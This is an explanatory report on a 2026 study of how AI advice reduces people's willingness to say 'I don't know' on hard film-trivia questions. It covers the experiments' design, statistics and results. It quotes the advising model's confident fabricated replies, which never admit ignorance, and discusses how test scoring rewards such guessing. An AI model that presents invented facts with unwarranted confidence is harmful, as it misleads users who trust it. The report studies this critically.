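# The 2026 study of AI advice, accuracy and confidence

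## The study in brief and the terms it uses

An AI assistant will answer almost any question, including questions on which it has no good information. In July 2026, three researchers working in France and Italy published evidence that people become much less willing to say "I don't know" when an AI answer is available, even if that answer is wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Everyone was given the same six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the others had only their own memory. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's advice would nearly always be wrong.

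People declined to answer 44% of the questions without the advice and 3% with it. With the advice, the share of questions they got right fell from 27% to 9%, while their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 30 to 76. These three results come from different experiments in the series, although The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) printed them side by side as if they came from one comparison. In all three results, the people had no money at stake in their answers.

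Chiara Marcoccia works at the École Normale Supérieure in France. Walter Quattrociocchi, whom Scientific American lists as a full professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome, studies human judgment, the spread of information and language models. Valerio Capraro is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca. All three designed the experiments, and Marcoccia and Capraro analyzed the data and wrote the first draft. They posted the paper on 15 July 2026 on arXiv, a server where researchers share work before journal review, and put their data, code and instructions in a public repository. A week later, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, described the study as still awaiting peer review. No revised version or journal publication had been found by early December 2026.

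### The decision to answer at all

When people answer a question, they judge both what the answer is and whether they know it well enough to give it. The answer threshold is the minimum level of confidence at which a person gives an answer instead of withholding it. Someone who half remembers a red shirt from a film may write "red" if their threshold is low, or "I don't know" if it is high, even with the same memory.

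Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to know whether the mere availability of an AI answer changes that decision. Capraro, quoted by The Next Web, says this matters because saying "I don't know" is how people recognize the limits of their own knowledge. People who admit they don't know something may also look it up, which they have no reason to do if they feel sure of a wrong answer.

"Availability" means that participants could get the AI's advice, whether or not they used it. In the first four experiments (1a, 1b, 2 and 3), participants chose for each question whether to ask for advice. In the fifth, Study 4, the advice appeared on the screen unasked. In every experiment, the researchers compared everyone who could get advice with everyone who could not, so the first four show the effect of offering advice. But nearly everyone took up the offer. In Study 2, participants with no money at stake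 asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. The results are therefore much better evidence about the effect of seeing an AI's answer than about the effect of having an AI tool and not using it.

### What the measures measure

Suppose a participant called Dana works through the six questions without AI. She answers four, types "I don't know" for the fifth and leaves the sixth blank. One of her four answers is right.

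Judgment suspension is the share of the six questions that a participant declines to answer. Dana's is two out of six, or 33%. Blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing all count as declining. A hesitant guess, such as "green?", counts as an attempt to answer.

Accuracy, which the paper calls "correctness", is the share of all six questions that a participant answers correctly, with suspended answers counted as not correct. Dana's accuracy is one out of six, or 17%. Accuracy when answering is the share of correct answers among only the questions that the participant did not suspend. Dana gave four answers and one was right, so her accuracy when answering is 25%.

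Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer can lower a person's accuracy when answering, but it leaves their accuracy unchanged. Suppose Dana had also guessed on the last two questions and missed both. Her judgment suspension would drop from 33% to zero and her accuracy when answering from 25% to 17%, but her accuracy would stay at one out of six. Accuracy can fall only if a person loses a right answer that they would otherwise have given. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore read the drop in accuracy from 27% to 9% as a sign that the advice displaced correct answers, in addition to replacing any "I don't know" responses with errors.

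Confidence is the participant's own rating, and only Study 2 measured it. After each answer, the researchers asked, "How confident are you about your answer?" Participants replied on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged each person's ratings. If Dana enters 70, 60, 50 and 40 for the four answers she gave and 10 for each of the two she withheld, her average is 40. Ratings on withheld answers are a little hard to interpret, because someone who is sure they don't know might reasonably enter either 0 or 100.

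Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. On the four questions Dana answered, her confidence averaged 55 and she got 25% right, so she was overconfident by 30 points. Calibration is separate from knowledge. If she had rated each of those answers at 25, her average confidence would have matched her results exactly, but she would have known no more about films. High confidence can also be well calibrated, as an average of 76 would be for someone who is right about three times in four.

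### How the experiments make their comparisons

The researchers used random assignment, meaning that chance decided whether a participant was in the AI condition, with advice, or the baseline condition, without it. Film lovers, cautious people and habitual guessers therefore spread about evenly across the groups, which makes a large difference in results hard to attribute to who was in each group. Each participant saw only one condition, so the claim that advice lowered accuracy is based on comparing the averages of two groups, not on watching a particular person know an answer and then abandon it.

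Studies 2, 3 and 4 have a two-by-two design, in which AI advice and stakes were each either present or absent, making four groups. In the groups with stakes, a participant earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for a suspended one.

Under that payment rule, a participant who cares only about the money does better to write "I don't know" when an answer seems more likely wrong than right. If the chance of being right is p, an answer is worth 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) = 0.20p − 0.10 dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. In the groups without stakes, a wrong answer cost nothing, so participants had no financial reason to hold back even a wild guess.

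With four groups, researchers can also test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. They calculate it as a difference between two differences. In an invented example, financial stakes raise judgment suspension by ten percentage points among people without AI and by two points among people with it. The interaction is two minus ten, or minus eight points, which means that AI advice reduced the effect of the stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted this kind of negative interaction in all three experiments.

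They had preregistered that prediction. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* defines preregistration as specifying the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan where others can find it before seeing the outcomes, and then reporting every planned analysis. This is meant to stop the results from influencing the choice of analysis. A researcher with enough freedom to pick measures and subgroups after seeing the results can find an apparent effect in noise. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that a preregistered claim carries more weight the more specific it is and the more easily the data could contradict it.

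The data did not support the prediction. None of the three experiments showed a statistically significant interaction between AI advice and stakes. Because the plan was public, the researchers could not change their hypothesis unnoticed.

The authors preregistered four of the five experiments, but none of the three headline figures comes from a preregistered test. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b, which they did not preregister because it nearly duplicated Study 1a. In Studies 2 to 4, the preregistered tests concerned judgment suspension, and the authors label their analyses of accuracy and confidence exploratory.

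This hardly matters for judgment suspension, because Study 1a was preregistered and found a fall from 36% to 6%, and each later experiment also found a large drop. Accuracy also fell in all three samples in which the researchers analyzed it. The 46-point gap in confidence is far too big to be a product of flexible analysis, but the estimate of its exact size comes from a single experiment.

### Why the advice had to be wrong

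Following good advice is usually sensible, but people tend to do it too little. Another team based at Capraro's university ran two experiments in which seven artificial advisers, some more able than the participant and some less, helped 89 participants make decisions. The University of Milano-Bicocca reports in *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) that the participants did better after hearing advice, but not by as much as they could have. They gave their own opinion too much weight, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. The shortfall was especially large with the best advisers, whose advice would have helped most.

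A person can rely heavily on an AI model without making a mistake. Researchers in this field speak of appropriate reliance. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* treats both accepting faulty advice and rejecting useful advice without adequate reason as errors, and describes a good user as one who relies on the AI more when its advice is better and less when it is worse.

If the model in these experiments were nearly always right, it would be harder to study when people say "I don't know". Participants would ask the model, read the correct answer and type it in. They would suspend judgment far less often and be far more confident, and both changes would be justified because they would have the answer. Researchers could not tell a participant who had stopped considering whether they knew the answer from one who had considered it and sensibly concluded that the model's answer was correct.

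Marcoccia and colleagues separated the two possibilities by choosing questions on which Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, tends to hallucinate (make up fluent, false answers). For example, when asked about the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, the model gave blue in one reply and bright yellow with black trim in another, but the uniform is white and red. When the advice is this unreliable, a drop in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect knowledge gained from the model. The authors also argue that the drop cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

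That second claim is right about the tool but less secure about the people using it. The model was unreliable on these questions, and people who relied on it did worse. Whether relying on it was unreasonable depends on what they could have expected beforehand. Someone whose AI assistant has mostly been right about everyday matters has some grounds to expect a right answer about a football shirt, and someone who doesn't remember the shirt has little to check the answer against. People who gave up "I don't know" for the wrong advice ended up worse informed and more sure of themselves, but that does not establish that they were foolish to trust the answer when they first saw it.

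## How the five experiments were set up

All six questions are about something visible on screen in a film. The table gives the answer Marcoccia and colleagues were looking for, the looser answers they also accepted, and three of the AI model's replies, which they stored and later reused as advice.

| Question | Full answer | Also accepted | The model's stored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is on the bow of the pirate ship from *Asterix and Obelix*? | A sea monster or a griffin | A monster, a dragon, a bird | Boar; crocodile; wolf |
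| What is Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*? | A crown braid (or milkmaid, German, Heidi or halo braid) | A braid going around her head | Finger waves; two braids coiled above the ears; loose waves |
| What color is the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*? | White and red | White, red | Blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim |
| What vehicle does Monica drive in *Like a Cat on a Highway*? | A blue 2008 Toyota Aygo | A car, an old car, a blue car, a Toyota | 2007 Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; 1960 Fiat 600 |
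| What color is the turtle in the animated film *Momo*? | Green, with a brown shell that glows blue | Green, brown, blue | Gray; yellow with black patterns; green |
| What pet does Asenath have in *Joseph: King of Dreams*? | A gray-brown cat named Akia | A cat | Monkey; falcon; dove |

The answer key accepts answers as simple as "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "green" for the turtle and "a cat" for the pet. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that someone remembered the film or had even seen it, and some people without advice will have scored points through sensible guesses. *Like a Cat on a Highway* is an Italian comedy, and in four of the five experiments the researchers recruited only people based in the United States.

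### The model behind the advice

The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the Chinese company StepFun released in February 2026. The researchers picked it because it was easy to build into Qualtrics, the survey software they used. They never showed participants its name, so people in the AI condition knew they were consulting an AI but not which one. They had to judge it by the text they saw and their experience with such tools in general. In describing their procedure, the researchers don't mention warning or reassuring participants about how often the AI was right.

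Step 3.5 Flash is a capable model, but its factual knowledge is patchy. The StepFun Team's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes a model with 196 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It uses only about 11 billion of them at a time, which makes it fast and cheap to run. The team designed it mainly for coding and for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. It scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

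The base version of the model got 31.6% right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. (A base model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant.) That was a respectable score for a base model. The six that the StepFun Team compared scored between 20.6% and 35.3%, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, got 27.0% with more than three times as many parameters.

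The stored replies sound confident, and the model doesn't admit to not knowing in any of the 18. In one, it wrote that "Monica, played by Monica Bellucci, drives an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio." The actress is Paola Cortellesi, and the car is a Toyota. In another, it gave Asenath "a female capuchin monkey that she keeps as a companion." In a third, it got the hairstyle wrong and added a pentagram-shaped birthmark on Agatha's neck, when the character's birthmark is on her face and is shaped like Mexico.

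A few of the replies would still earn a participant a point. One says the turtle is green, which counts as correct. Another describes the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, so someone who copied down only "white" would be right. Each question had three equally likely replies, so a participant who asked for advice every time and copied it faithfully would average a third of a point from the turtle question, and another third if the coders gave credit for the white uniform. That is between 6% and 11% of the six questions, a range that includes the 9% that people with advice and no stakes actually scored. On the vehicle question, a participant who read about a Fiat and typed "a car" would also score.

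### Why a text-trained model invents small visual details

NVIDIA's model card, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), lists text as the model's only kind of input, output and training data. The model can learn about a football shirt in a film only from what people have written about it, and people don't write down most of what they see.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, known as reporting bias, in image captions. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium will probably write that they are at the game, not how many people are standing behind the field. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, described where one thing was in relation to another.

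The evidence from Kamath and colleagues bears only indirectly on the film questions. They studied models that learn from images and text together, and they left color out because such models learn it fairly easily from pictures, where black shoes and black horses look much the same color. A model trained only on text can't learn color this way. Kamath and colleagues point out that "green banana" is a more likely phrase in writing than "yellow banana", although most bananas people eat are yellow. Film reviewers presumably have even less reason to mention the color of a cartoon turtle.

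Models are least reliable on facts that people seldom write down. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests language models on concepts that don't exist, earlier research has firmly established that models fabricate more about concepts that appear less often in their training text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical reason. They relate two tasks, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones, and prove that a base model that is bad at telling them apart must also produce errors:

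error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model wrongly sorts statements in a hypothetical test where half are true and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible false statements. The last term, δ, is the size of the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary training.

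To illustrate the formula, suppose there are ten plausible color schemes for the team's uniform, only one of which is right, and the model's training data contains nothing about it. The model gives each scheme a probability of 10%. The threshold for acceptance is one in nine, or about 11%, so the model accepts none of them. It therefore classifies every false statement correctly and every true one incorrectly, for a misclassification rate of 50%. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/9, or about 89%. The model's actual error rate would be 90%, because nine of the ten schemes it might name are false.

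The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, such as the name of a pet in a lesser-known animated film, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The share of these facts that appear only once in the training text is a rough minimum for a base model's error rate on them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

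A model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models usually don't because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

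Step 3.5 Flash also gave conflicting answers about the pirate ship, naming a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Researchers can use disagreement between repeated answers to detect hallucinations. Participants saw only one of the three stored replies to each question, so they could not make this comparison.

### How other chatbots answered the same questions

On 9 July 2026, six days before they posted the paper, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three widely used commercial systems, the six questions. In the heading above the answers, they write that several leading models hallucinate. But by their own answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right, missing only the one about Monica's vehicle. ChatGPT-5.5 answered that she rode a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she had no car of her own and took the bus.

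Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse. It was right about the hairstyle, the uniform and the cat, but said the turtle's shell was purple. It got the make of Monica's car right but wrongly identified the car as a 2016 Toyota Auris. When asked about the pirate ship, it said there was no single animal because the artist drew different figureheads in different comic albums. That answer isn't in the key, though it seems fair because the question doesn't specify a film.

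These chatbots seem to have had help that Step 3.5 Flash lacked, since several of their replies included pictures and some cited websites. One source for the cat's name was a fan site, and one for the Toyota was a database of cars in films. So at least some of the details were in writing, and a system that could look them up had a good chance of finding them.

The advice in the experiments was wrong because of the particular model and how the researchers used it. AI systems in general could answer most of these questions by July 2026. The researchers write that they have no reason to think the choice of model influenced how participants behaved. They may be right about people's willingness to say "I don't know", since participants never learned the model's name and any fluent answer might have had the same effect. But the choice of model must have affected accuracy, because people who copied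 their answers from ChatGPT-5.5 would have got most of the questions right.

### What changed from one study to the next

From one experiment to the next, the researchers changed how the advice arrived and what an answer could cost.

| Study | Participants analyzed | AI advice | Stakes | Confidence ratings | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live from the model | None | No | Yes |
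| 1b | 310 | On request, from stored replies | None | No | No |
| 2 | 812 | On request, from stored replies | For half the participants, explained once before the task | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 843 | On request, from stored replies | For half the participants, repeated at every question | No | Yes |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically, from stored replies | For half the participants, repeated at every question | No | Yes |

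In Study 1a, participants in the AI condition could submit each question to the AI tool. If they did, Qualtrics sent the question to Step 3.5 Flash with an instruction to answer briefly, and the reply appeared on their screen. They then had to type in an answer themselves, even if they wanted to follow the advice.

About 10% of requests to the model failed. Participants who asked for advice and got none were in much the same position as those in the baseline condition, but the analysis still counted them as having AI. If anything, these failures would make the effect of the advice look smaller than it was.

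Study 1b fixed that problem by replacing the live model with stored replies. For each question, the researchers took three replies that Step 3.5 Flash had generated during Study 1a and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. Everyone who asked therefore got a complete answer without delay.

Neither of these experiments put money at stake, so people might have copied the AI's reply only because it was the easiest way to fill in the box. In Study 2, the researchers therefore added stakes for half the participants in each condition. These participants could gain or lose $0.10 on each of six questions, for a maximum of $0.60. The researchers call the incentives modest, although $0.60 was more than the base pay for taking part.

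Study 2 also added the confidence ratings. Studies 1a and 1b had recorded what people answered but not how sure they were, so someone who copied an answer while doubting it looked the same in the data as someone who believed it.

In Study 2, the researchers explained the payment rule only before the task began, so participants could easily have stopped thinking about the money by the fourth question. Study 3 put a reminder of the rule next to every question, which made it a better test of whether stakes matter. It also left out the confidence ratings, which is an advantage because rating their confidence after every answer could change how people approach the next question.

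In the experiments before Study 4, the people who saw advice had asked for it. Someone who clicks to get an answer has put a little effort into getting it and may already have decided to use it. Study 4 removed that choice by automatically showing a stored reply next to each question, much as a search engine or an app may display AI answers that nobody requested.

### Recruitment and sample size

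The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid each a base rate of £0.30. From Study 1b on, they admitted only people based in the United States and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment in the series.

Each sample was slightly larger than planned because some people completed the survey without registering their submission on Prolific. Some people also appeared in the data more than once. The researchers kept each person's first submission and removed the rest, a total of 72 of the 3,204 complete responses across the five experiments.

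The researchers based the sample sizes on how many people they would need to detect an effect of a given size. For Study 1a, they calculated that 254 participants would give them a 99% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two conditions, and they aimed for 300. Studies 2, 3 and 4 needed more people because the predicted interaction between AI advice and stakes could be much subtler. Each needed 648 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an interaction that accounted for only about 2% of the variation between participants, and the researchers aimed for 800, or 200 in each of the four groups. The interaction did not appear in any of the three experiments, and the large samples make that result more informative.

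### Scoring and hypotheses

Participants typed their responses freely, so two of the authors decided by hand which ones counted as answers. They included even hesitant guesses. For example, "green?" in response to the turtle question counted as an answer, which was also correct. From Study 2 on, the same two authors also marked each answer against the key.

The researchers report that the two coders agreed almost completely and settled their few disagreements by discussion. The researchers had planned to check the coding of Study 1a with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't because both were unreliable.

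For Study 1a, the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people in the AI condition would suspend judgment less often than people in the baseline condition. They expected the same in Study 1b. For Studies 2, 3 and 4, they preregistered two hypotheses about stakes, which they tested by fitting this equation to the data:

judgment suspension = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × stakes + b₃ × AI × stakes

"AI" is 1 for participants with advice and 0 for those without, and "stakes" is 1 for participants with money at stake and 0 for those without. So b₀ is the average suspension among people who had neither, b₁ is the effect of advice when no money is at stake, b₂ is the effect of stakes on people without advice, and b₃ is the interaction between advice and stakes.

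The main hypothesis was that the interaction, b₃, would be negative. The researchers also predicted that b₂ would be positive, because people working from memory should withhold more of the answers they doubt when mistakes cost them money. The same preregistered equation estimates b₁, the drop in "I don't know" answers that gives the paper its title, but neither hypothesis concerned it.

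## How often people said "I don't know"

In all five experiments, people with AI advice almost never said "I don't know". The table shows how often people gave that answer, called judgment suspension, in every group that Marcoccia and colleagues tested. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the rate was with advice, calculated before rounding.

| Study | Stakes | Baseline condition | AI condition | Drop with advice |
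|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | 29 |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | 41 |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 16 |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 19 |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 30 |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 33 |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 33 |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 32 |

When no money was at stake, people without advice said "I don't know" to about two of the six questions, averaged over the five experiments. People with advice said it about once in every 36 questions. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. The smallest, 16 points in Study 2, was almost seven times its standard error, which is the typical amount an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants.

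### Why the baseline moved and the AI figure did not

With no money at stake, the rate of "I don't know" answers in the AI condition stayed between 1% and 6%. The 6% is probably partly due to the live model in Study 1a, which failed to reply to about a tenth of requests. If people who got no reply said "I don't know" as often as people in the baseline condition, those failures would have added almost four points. Without them, the rate would have been close to the 3% in Study 1b.

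The baseline rate of "I don't know" responses ranged from 17% to 44% across the eight comparisons, although the questions were the same. The 44% reported in headlines is the top of that range, and the accompanying 41-point drop is the largest of the eight. Most of the other drops were around 30 points. The proportional change varied less, with advice removing at least four-fifths of these responses in every row of the table. The results therefore support the claim that advice nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses more consistently than they support any particular point drop.

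Some of the variation in the baseline is probably chance. People without AI did the same task in Studies 1a and 1b, and their rates of "I don't know" were 36% and 44%, a gap that could easily arise between two groups of about 155 people. But the 17% in Study 2 is too far from the other rates to be explained by chance.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the confidence ratings in Study 2 may have encouraged people to guess. This makes sense, because a rating lets people give an answer and still express doubt. They can type "green" for the color of the turtle and then rate their confidence at 5 out of 100. Without the scale, the obvious way to express that much doubt is to write "I don't know". People without advice or stakes in Study 2 reported an average confidence of only 30, which fits with many of their answers being guesses.

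Study 3 dropped the ratings, and the baseline figure went back up to 32%. For people with no money at stake, the ratings were the only planned difference between the two experiments, since the new payment reminders went only to the groups with stakes. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it directly. They recruited the two samples separately and did not randomly assign people to give ratings or not.

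If they are right, a small change to a questionnaire can greatly affect how often people say "I don't know". The confidence scale would have lowered the baseline by about 15 points, more than money raised it in any of the experiments. The rate at which people admit ignorance in ordinary life, without AI, could be well outside the range in the table.

### What money changed

As the researchers had predicted, people without advice declined more questions when they had money at stake. The increase was modest in all three experiments: four points in Study 2, nine in Study 3 and five in Study 4.

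Only the increase in Study 3 was statistically significant in the preregistered analysis (p = .003). The p-values for the other two increases were .117 and .119. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. Since all three increases were in the predicted direction, stakes probably make people working from memory a little more cautious.

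Among people with advice, stakes made no detectable difference in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4, which repeated the payment rule at every question, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by six percentage points, from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and from 1% to 7% in Study 4. The Next Web reports a rise "from 3% to 8%", but the 3% is the rate without stakes in Study 1b and the 8% is the rate with stakes in Study 3.

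Those six points closed only about a fifth of the gap that advice had created. People with advice and money at stake still answered more than nine in ten questions. They got most of those answers wrong and would have earned more by leaving all six boxes blank.

### The prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a negative interaction, in which advice would weaken the effect of stakes. They reasoned that money gives people a motive to say "I don't know", but that the appeal of a fluent answer might override it.

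The next table compares the effect of stakes with and without advice. All figures except the p-values are in percentage points, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Study | Increase with stakes, baseline condition | Increase with stakes, AI condition | Interaction | 95% confidence interval | p |
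|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | −3.4 | −10 to 3 | .312 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6.2 | −2.8 | −11 to 5 | .506 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −7 to 10 | .784 |

None of the interactions was significant, and the one in Study 4 was slightly positive. (One sentence of the paper gives the first p-value as .274, but the supplementary tables and the main account of Study 2 both have .312.)

In Study 4, higher stakes led to an increase of six points among people with advice and five points among people without it. The first increase was highly significant and the second was not, because nearly everyone with advice answered every question, which made the averages in those groups very precise. This difference in significance doesn't show that money matters only when AI is present. Concluding that two effects differ because only one is significant is a common mistake in studies of interactions, according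 to the research-methods blog Data Colada.

### What the missing interaction does and does not mean

The null result does rule out the strongest version of the prediction, that advice makes people indifferent to the stakes. If it did, judgment suspension in the AI condition would not have risen. In Studies 3 and 4 it did rise, and the increase was almost four times its standard error.

Advice may still have reduced the effect of stakes. The precision-weighted average of the three interactions is about −2 points, with a confidence interval from −6 to 2. Stakes raised the baseline figure by only about six points on average, so advice might have removed none of that effect, a third of it, or most of it.

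The experiments were large, but an interaction is hard to measure. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, when groups are of equal size, an interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect (the average effect of one factor across both levels of the other). According to Data Colada, showing that an effect disappears under some condition typically takes at least twice as many people per group as showing that the effect exists, and showing that it falls by 70% takes four times as many. With about 200 people per group, the effect of stakes in the baseline condition was significant in only one of three experiments, so a test of whether advice weakened that effect was unlikely to detect a weakening even if there was one.

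The researchers planned their samples to detect an interaction that explained about 2% of the variation between participants. In these data, that corresponds to about 14 points in Study 2 and 17 or 18 points in Studies 3 and 4. Even if advice had completely cancelled the effect of stakes, the interaction would have been only as big as that effect, which was between four and nine points. The samples were therefore sized to reliably detect an interaction much bigger than the one the hypothesis implied.

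A further difficulty, which more participants would not solve, is that judgment suspension was close to zero with advice, and a percentage point means something different there. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* gives the example of an imaginary company whose mentoring program makes employees less likely to quit. The program cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is about four times as large on site in percentage points, but proportionally larger for remote workers, where the program prevents 76% of departures instead of 30%. Both descriptions are correct, and which one is more useful depends on the decision the company has to make.

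The film experiments have the same ambiguity. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by nine points without advice, an increase of just over a quarter, and by six points with advice, a more than fourfold increase. In Study 4, stakes raised the baseline rate by about a seventh and multiplied the rate with AI advice by almost six. In proportional terms, stakes had a larger effect with advice than without it, an interaction in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

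The choice of scale matters because psychologists usually want to know about something they can't observe, such as how cautious a person has become, which a percentage measures only indirectly. Equal changes in a percentage can reflect unequal changes in the underlying mental process. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) compares this to a 100-kilometer drive, where raising your speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but raising it from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

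Suppose that people's confidence in their possible answers follows a bell curve, and that stakes raise everyone's threshold for answering by the same amount. In Study 3, a shift large enough to raise the share of "I don't know" responses from 32% to 41% without advice would raise it from 2% to only 3% with AI advice, because so few answers lie that far out in the tail of the curve. The actual figure with advice was 8%, so if the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, money raised the threshold more for people with advice than for people without it. In Study 2, the same calculation predicts a rise from 1.4% to 2.0% with advice, close to the 1.8% that the researchers found. The seemingly weaker effect of stakes on people with advice in Study 2 is therefore about what one would expect if stakes had affected both groups equally.

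This reading relies on small numbers. In Study 3, the people with advice and no stakes gave only about 20 "I don't know" responses in total, which could all have come from four very cautious people. The group with advice and stakes gave about 100. The rise is real, but any estimate of the ratio between the two figures is imprecise.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that advice and stakes acted largely independently. This fairly describes the percentages, which rose by similar amounts in both conditions. However, the conclusion does not establish that advice and stakes influence separate mental processes, and it may understate how strongly people with advice responded to the money.

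### Advice nobody asked for

When people received the advice automatically in Study 4, the rate of "I don't know" answers fell by 33 points without stakes and by 32 points with them. In Study 3, where people had to request the advice, it fell by 30 and 33 points, respectively. The drop therefore doesn't depend on people asking for the advice. An AI answer that a search engine shows unprompted at the top of the page could plausibly have much the same effect as one the user sought.

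The close match is less surprising given that most people in Study 3 asked for advice on most questions, and so saw nearly as much of it as people in Study 4. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice within a single experiment, so they can't compare the two precisely. In Study 4, the advice appeared with the question, so the study doesn't show whether people who had already decided on "I don't know" would change their minds after seeing an AI's answer.

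In Study 3, people with money at stake requested advice less often, so some of their additional "I don't know" responses may have come on questions where they never saw the AI's answer. Participants in Study 4 always saw the AI's answer, and having money at stake still raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by six points, so these additional responses came from people who had seen an answer and chose not to give it.

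In an earlier experiment, access to information had the opposite effect. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada asked about 100 people general knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and gave half of them internet access. Those with access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know an answer, Fortune (2015) reported. The university's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* suggests this may be because going online let people confirm their answer or satisfy their curiosity, which is rewarding.

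The two experiments differ in many ways, including the difficulty of the questions, but the most important difference may be what "I don't know" meant. Risko reports in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that the Waterloo participants had to say whether they thought they knew the answer, so their "I don't know" described their own memory. In the film experiments it was a final response, which people gave after they had seen the AI's answer or had the chance to. Someone who read that the football uniform was blue and typed "blue" might still have admitted that they didn't remember it themselves, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask about that. Their results show that people with advice stopped withholding answers, but not whether those people believed they had known the answers all along.

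## How accurate and how confident people were

The answers people gave in place of "I don't know" were mostly wrong, and people with advice also gave fewer right answers than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues marked the answers in Studies 2, 3 and 4, and the table shows the percentage of each group's responses that were correct, wrong or suspended. The paper gives the correct and suspended shares, and the wrong answers make up the rest. The last column leaves out the suspended questions.

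| Study | Stakes | Condition | Correct | Wrong | Suspended | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Baseline | 27.6 | 55.1 | 17.3 | 33.4 |
| 2 | No | AI | 10.0 | 88.6 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | Yes | Baseline | 33.4 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| 2 | Yes | AI | 17.3 | 80.9 | 1.8 | 17.6 |
| 3 | No | Baseline | 27.8 | 40.5 | 31.7 | 40.7 |
| 3 | No | AI | 10.5 | 87.8 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | Yes | Baseline | 26.9 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 45.4 |
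| 3 | Yes | AI | 16.0 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 17.4 |
| 4 | No | Baseline | 27.1 | 38.4 | 34.5 | 41.4 |
| 4 | No | AI | 7.2 | 91.6 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | Yes | Baseline | 27.1 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | Yes | AI | 14.3 | 78.6 | 7.1 | 15.4 |

When no money was at stake, people without advice got 27% to 28% of the questions right in all three experiments. With advice, they got 7% to 11% right. On average, that is about 1.7 out of six questions without advice and just over 0.5 with it. Each drop was more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

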